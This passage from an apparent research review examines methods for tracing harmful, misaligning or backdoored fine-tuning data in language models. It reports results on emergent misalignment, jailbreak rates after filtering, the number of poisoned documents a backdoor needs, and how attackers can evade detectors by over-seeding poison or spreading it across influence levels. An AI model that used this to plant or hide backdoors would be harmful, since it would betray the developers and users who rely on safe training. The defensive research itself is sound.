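DABUF had the best AUPRC on ToxicChat but did worse than both WildGuard and Llama Guard on XSTest. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the explicit harm in XSTest, which resembles the classifiers' training data. Even on ToxicChat, removing the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest would leave almost half of the harmful conversations in place. The figures may slightly overstate DABUF's performance, because they count all the harmful examples in the training set, including those that people had already confirmed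 for use as targets.

Pan and colleagues then removed each detector's top 100 examples and retrained the models. The models retrained after DABUF's removals gave the fewest unsafe answers in all four comparisons, including the two on XSTest, where WildGuard had found more of the harmful examples. This may be because DABUF finds the examples that do the most damage. But the test sets had only 30 and 20 prompts, and in three of the four comparisons DABUF led WildGuard by only one or two prompts.

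A test on gender bias supports attribution more strongly, because most safety classifiers don't cover such bias. Pan and colleagues mixed 150 biased examples into 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation. They used 50 biased answers from the trained model as the target, which were short enough that no classifier was needed. Of DABUF's top 100 flags, 61 were biased examples with Llama and 67 with Gemma, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. Similarity between ordinary text embeddings did much worse, with an AUPRC of 0.09 against DABUF's 0.47 and 0.53.

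The cleaning worked fully on only one model. The bias measure was the difference in how often the model correctly identified male and female physicians. Removing the top 100 examples cut this gap from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma, which matches the gap with unbiased data. For Llama, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 with unbiased data. The 89 biased examples that remained were apparently enough to keep most of the bias.

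### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In these tests, the harmful examples resembled the harm they caused. That is not so in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning on insecure code. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can link the two:

1. They took two models that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion.
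2. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that another language model judged clearly misaligned.
3. They computed gradients for these answers, for 6,000 insecure code examples and for 6,000 closely matched secure ones.
4. They scored each code example by its average gradient similarity to the misaligned answers.

The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The insecure code therefore has something in common with the misaligned answers, although a reader would see no connection between them. How much they have in common depends heavily on the model.

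Before fine-tuning, the signal was weak or absent, with an AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A developer who screened the data with the original Mistral model would have learned nothing useful. Some of the separation in the misaligned models could come from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text, because those models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the matched secure ones.

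Using one model's gradients with another model's answers is also risky. Mistral's gradients worked almost as well with Qwen's misaligned answers (AUC 0.832), but Qwen's gradients with Mistral's answers gave an AUC of 0.247, which means that secure examples were usually ranked as more suspicious than insecure ones.

### What these AUCs mean for a single example

With 6,000 examples in each group, an AUC of 0.604 is clear evidence that the groups' scores differ, but an individual example's score is very weak evidence of which group it belongs to.

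Suppose that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves have the same width. If the analyst sets the cutoff so that it flags 1% of the secure examples, the results would be:

| | AUC 0.604 | AUC 0.865 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of insecure examples caught | 2.5% | 22% |
| Share of flags that are right, if half of the data is insecure | 72% | 96% |
| The same, if 1% of the data is insecure | 2.5% | 18% |
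| The same, if 250 in a million examples are insecure | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The second row corresponds to the test by Reddy and colleagues. The last row uses the same share of bad examples as the earlier base-rate calculation, and even the better AUC gives about 180 false alarms there for every correct flag.

Scores this weak can still help compare sources of data. If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging them over batches of 100 examples raises the AUC from 0.604 to 0.996, because the random differences between examples largely cancel. Examples from one source usually resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller. But finding which of several datasets pushes a model towards misaligned answers still requires a much less accurate score than finding a single bad file.

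### Filtering a large fine-tuning set

Reddy and colleagues also used gradient scores for bulk filtering. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for turning a language model into an assistant, in about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. They saved time by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They also compressed each layer's gradient into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity of two examples is then

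$$s=\sum_{\text{layers}}(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$$

This is the same identity as in the ghost dot-product, applied to compressed gradients.

The target set contained 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset, which the researchers sorted into clusters. They scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, called the rest SafeTulu, and fine-tuned several models on it. They tested the models with GCG, a standard jailbreak attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

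| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The reduction of up to 22% that Reddy and colleagues report is relative and refers to the three smaller models. For Qwen, it is a fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu did better than the judge, an earlier gradient method and random removal on all four models. A second attack, which approaches a harmful request gradually over a conversation, also succeeded least often with SafeTulu. Scores on tests of general ability, coding, maths and medicine mostly stayed close to those with the full dataset.

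This success contrasts with the weak results with models that had not yet been misaligned. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between ordinary instruction data and unsafe answers is more general than the link between insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour, and so depends less on which model supplies the gradients.

The comparison with the judge is less decisive than it appears in the table, because much of the 20% of data that the judge removed was probably chosen at random. The judge was a language model that gave each example a safety score from 0 to 5, and the researchers chose at random among examples tied at the cutoff. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths datasets and 15.5% of a coding dataset. Random choice among examples with the same harmless score would produce such even rates.

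A comparison at different cutoffs, using the smaller Llama model, shows where the advantage lies:

| Share of data removed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

After removing 5% or 10% of the data, the differences between the two methods are within the variation between training runs. Removing more data keeps helping up to 20% with the gradient score, but stops helping earlier with the other method. By 40%, neither method helps, probably because the filter has started to remove data that made the model safer.

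The gradient filter removed about 40% of two datasets meant to teach safe behaviour, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal to help with a crime. Refusals and harmful answers can follow very similar prompts, which may be why some refusals score highly. A high score is therefore not a reliable sign that an individual example is unsafe, even if removing the highest-scoring fifth makes the model safer overall.

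Other removed examples looked harmless. In one maths dataset, examples that contained a Python error message were 1.7 times as likely to be removed as the dataset's average example. Word problems and simple coding tasks were also over-represented among the removed examples in some datasets. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers to simple questions may teach a general habit of compliance, but they stress that they have not tested this. An analyst could test it by removing only the examples with error messages and retraining.

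### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Bulk filtering makes sense when thousands of examples each do a little harm, but a backdoor needs far fewer. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

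They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

Because the number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant, they become harder to detect as models and their training sets grow. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean ones were the same length, the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 7 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 155 million. For at least half of its flags to be right, a detector that catches all 250 poisoned documents could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 29,000 for the smaller model and one in 620,000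 for the larger. None of the attribution tests in this section comes close to that accuracy.

The defender doesn't have to catch every document, though. Finding 150 of the 250 would leave 100, too few for this attack in these experiments. But an attacker who expects the filter to catch 60% can plant 625 documents and still have 250 left. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened one of the backdoors, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poison survives data-level filtering, so removing suspicious data cannot be the only safeguard.

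### Tracing a backdoor that someone has seen

Once a backdoor has been observed, the triggered prompt and the model's answer can serve as the target for attribution. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested this on fine-tuned language models, using 5,000 instruction examples. It poisoned 5% of them by adding a short trigger to the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. The task was to find the poisoned examples, given a prompt that set off the backdoor.

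Scores based on the gradients of the model's parameters consistently did poorly, even though they had the right target and a fairly high share of the data was poisoned. The paper attributes this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. Its own method, which traces the behaviour through the model's internal representations, had an AUPRC of almost 100%, so those representations contained the information needed to find the poison, but the usual gradient comparison missed it. First-order In-Run values may also do poorly for this reason, although summing over the whole training run could give a different result.

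A method could also score well on a test like this merely by finding the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a stricter test with Qwen3-8B and science questions. A trigger leads to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. The training set also contains harmless examples in which the same trigger appears in other contexts with the right answer. A useful attribution score has to rank the poisoned examples above both these and ordinary clean examples, so the test counts false alarms on the harmless trigger examples separately.

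### Poisoned summaries

Some attacks use no trigger and change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied four such attacks on text summarisation models. The attacker altered the summaries in the training data by reversing their sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or introducing a demographic bias. Scores on standard measures of summary quality barely changed.

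The detector first uses a fast approximation to influence functions to estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, and keeps the 20% with the most influence, positive or negative. It then applies a separate content check for each type of attack, such as comparing a document's sentiment with its summary's.

With 10% of the data poisoned, the most influential fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. A random fifth would have contained 20%. Clean validation data works here because the poison has no trigger and so affects ordinary summaries. But only 36% to 43% of the examples in the most influential fifth were poisoned. The content checks raised that share to between 86% and 96%, so much of the precision came from knowing what kinds of attack to expect.

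Thota and Nilizadeh report that the two stages together found 84% to 94% of the poisoned examples. This cannot be the share of all poisoned examples, because the second stage receives only the top fifth that the first stage kept. If it is the share of the poisoned examples in that fifth, the detector found about 60% to 80% overall.

An attacker who knows about the method can also weaken it. Thota and Nilizadeh reported that it found 74% of the poisoned examples, down from 90%, when they spread those examples evenly across high, medium and low influence. Even without such evasion, three well-known backdoor detectors, including activation clustering, found less than 4%, because they are designed to detect the effects of a trigger and these attacks have none.

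### Poisoned code

The attack that Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied also has no trigger. It leaves the description of a programming task unchanged and replaces the secure solution with one that works but contains a vulnerability. Improta poisoned between 5% and 20% of a training set of about 1,200 examples, fine-tuned three small code models and tried three detectors:

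- Spectral signatures, which look for examples that stand out along the main directions of variation in the model's internal representations.
- Activation clustering, which divides these representations into two groups in the hope that one contains the poison.
- Semgrep, a program that scans the code itself for known unsafe patterns.

All three did best with 20% poison. Spectral signatures reached an F1 score of at most 0.34 and activation clustering 0.40, while flagging every example would have scored 0.33. A likely reason for the low score of spectral signatures is that Improta used the output of the part of the model that reads the task description, which was the same whether the code was secure or not.

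Semgrep reached an F1 score of 0.70, finding 149 of the 240 poisoned examples with 38 false alarms. When only 5% of the examples were poisoned, its F1 score was 0.40, and it found 35 of 60 with 80 false alarms. Semgrep needs no model, so it is a sensible first check for code, but it can only find vulnerabilities that match its rules.

Improta did not test attribution scores. A gradient depends on the code as well as the description, so it could in principle reveal the difference that spectral signatures missed. The closest evidence comes from Reddy and colleagues, who compared insecure and secure code and found that gradients separated the two well for one model but only slightly for the other. They used misaligned answers as the target, whereas an investigator of poisoned code would more naturally use the vulnerable code the model produced. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) takes this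 approach, tracing malicious completions reported by users to the fine-tuning files responsible.
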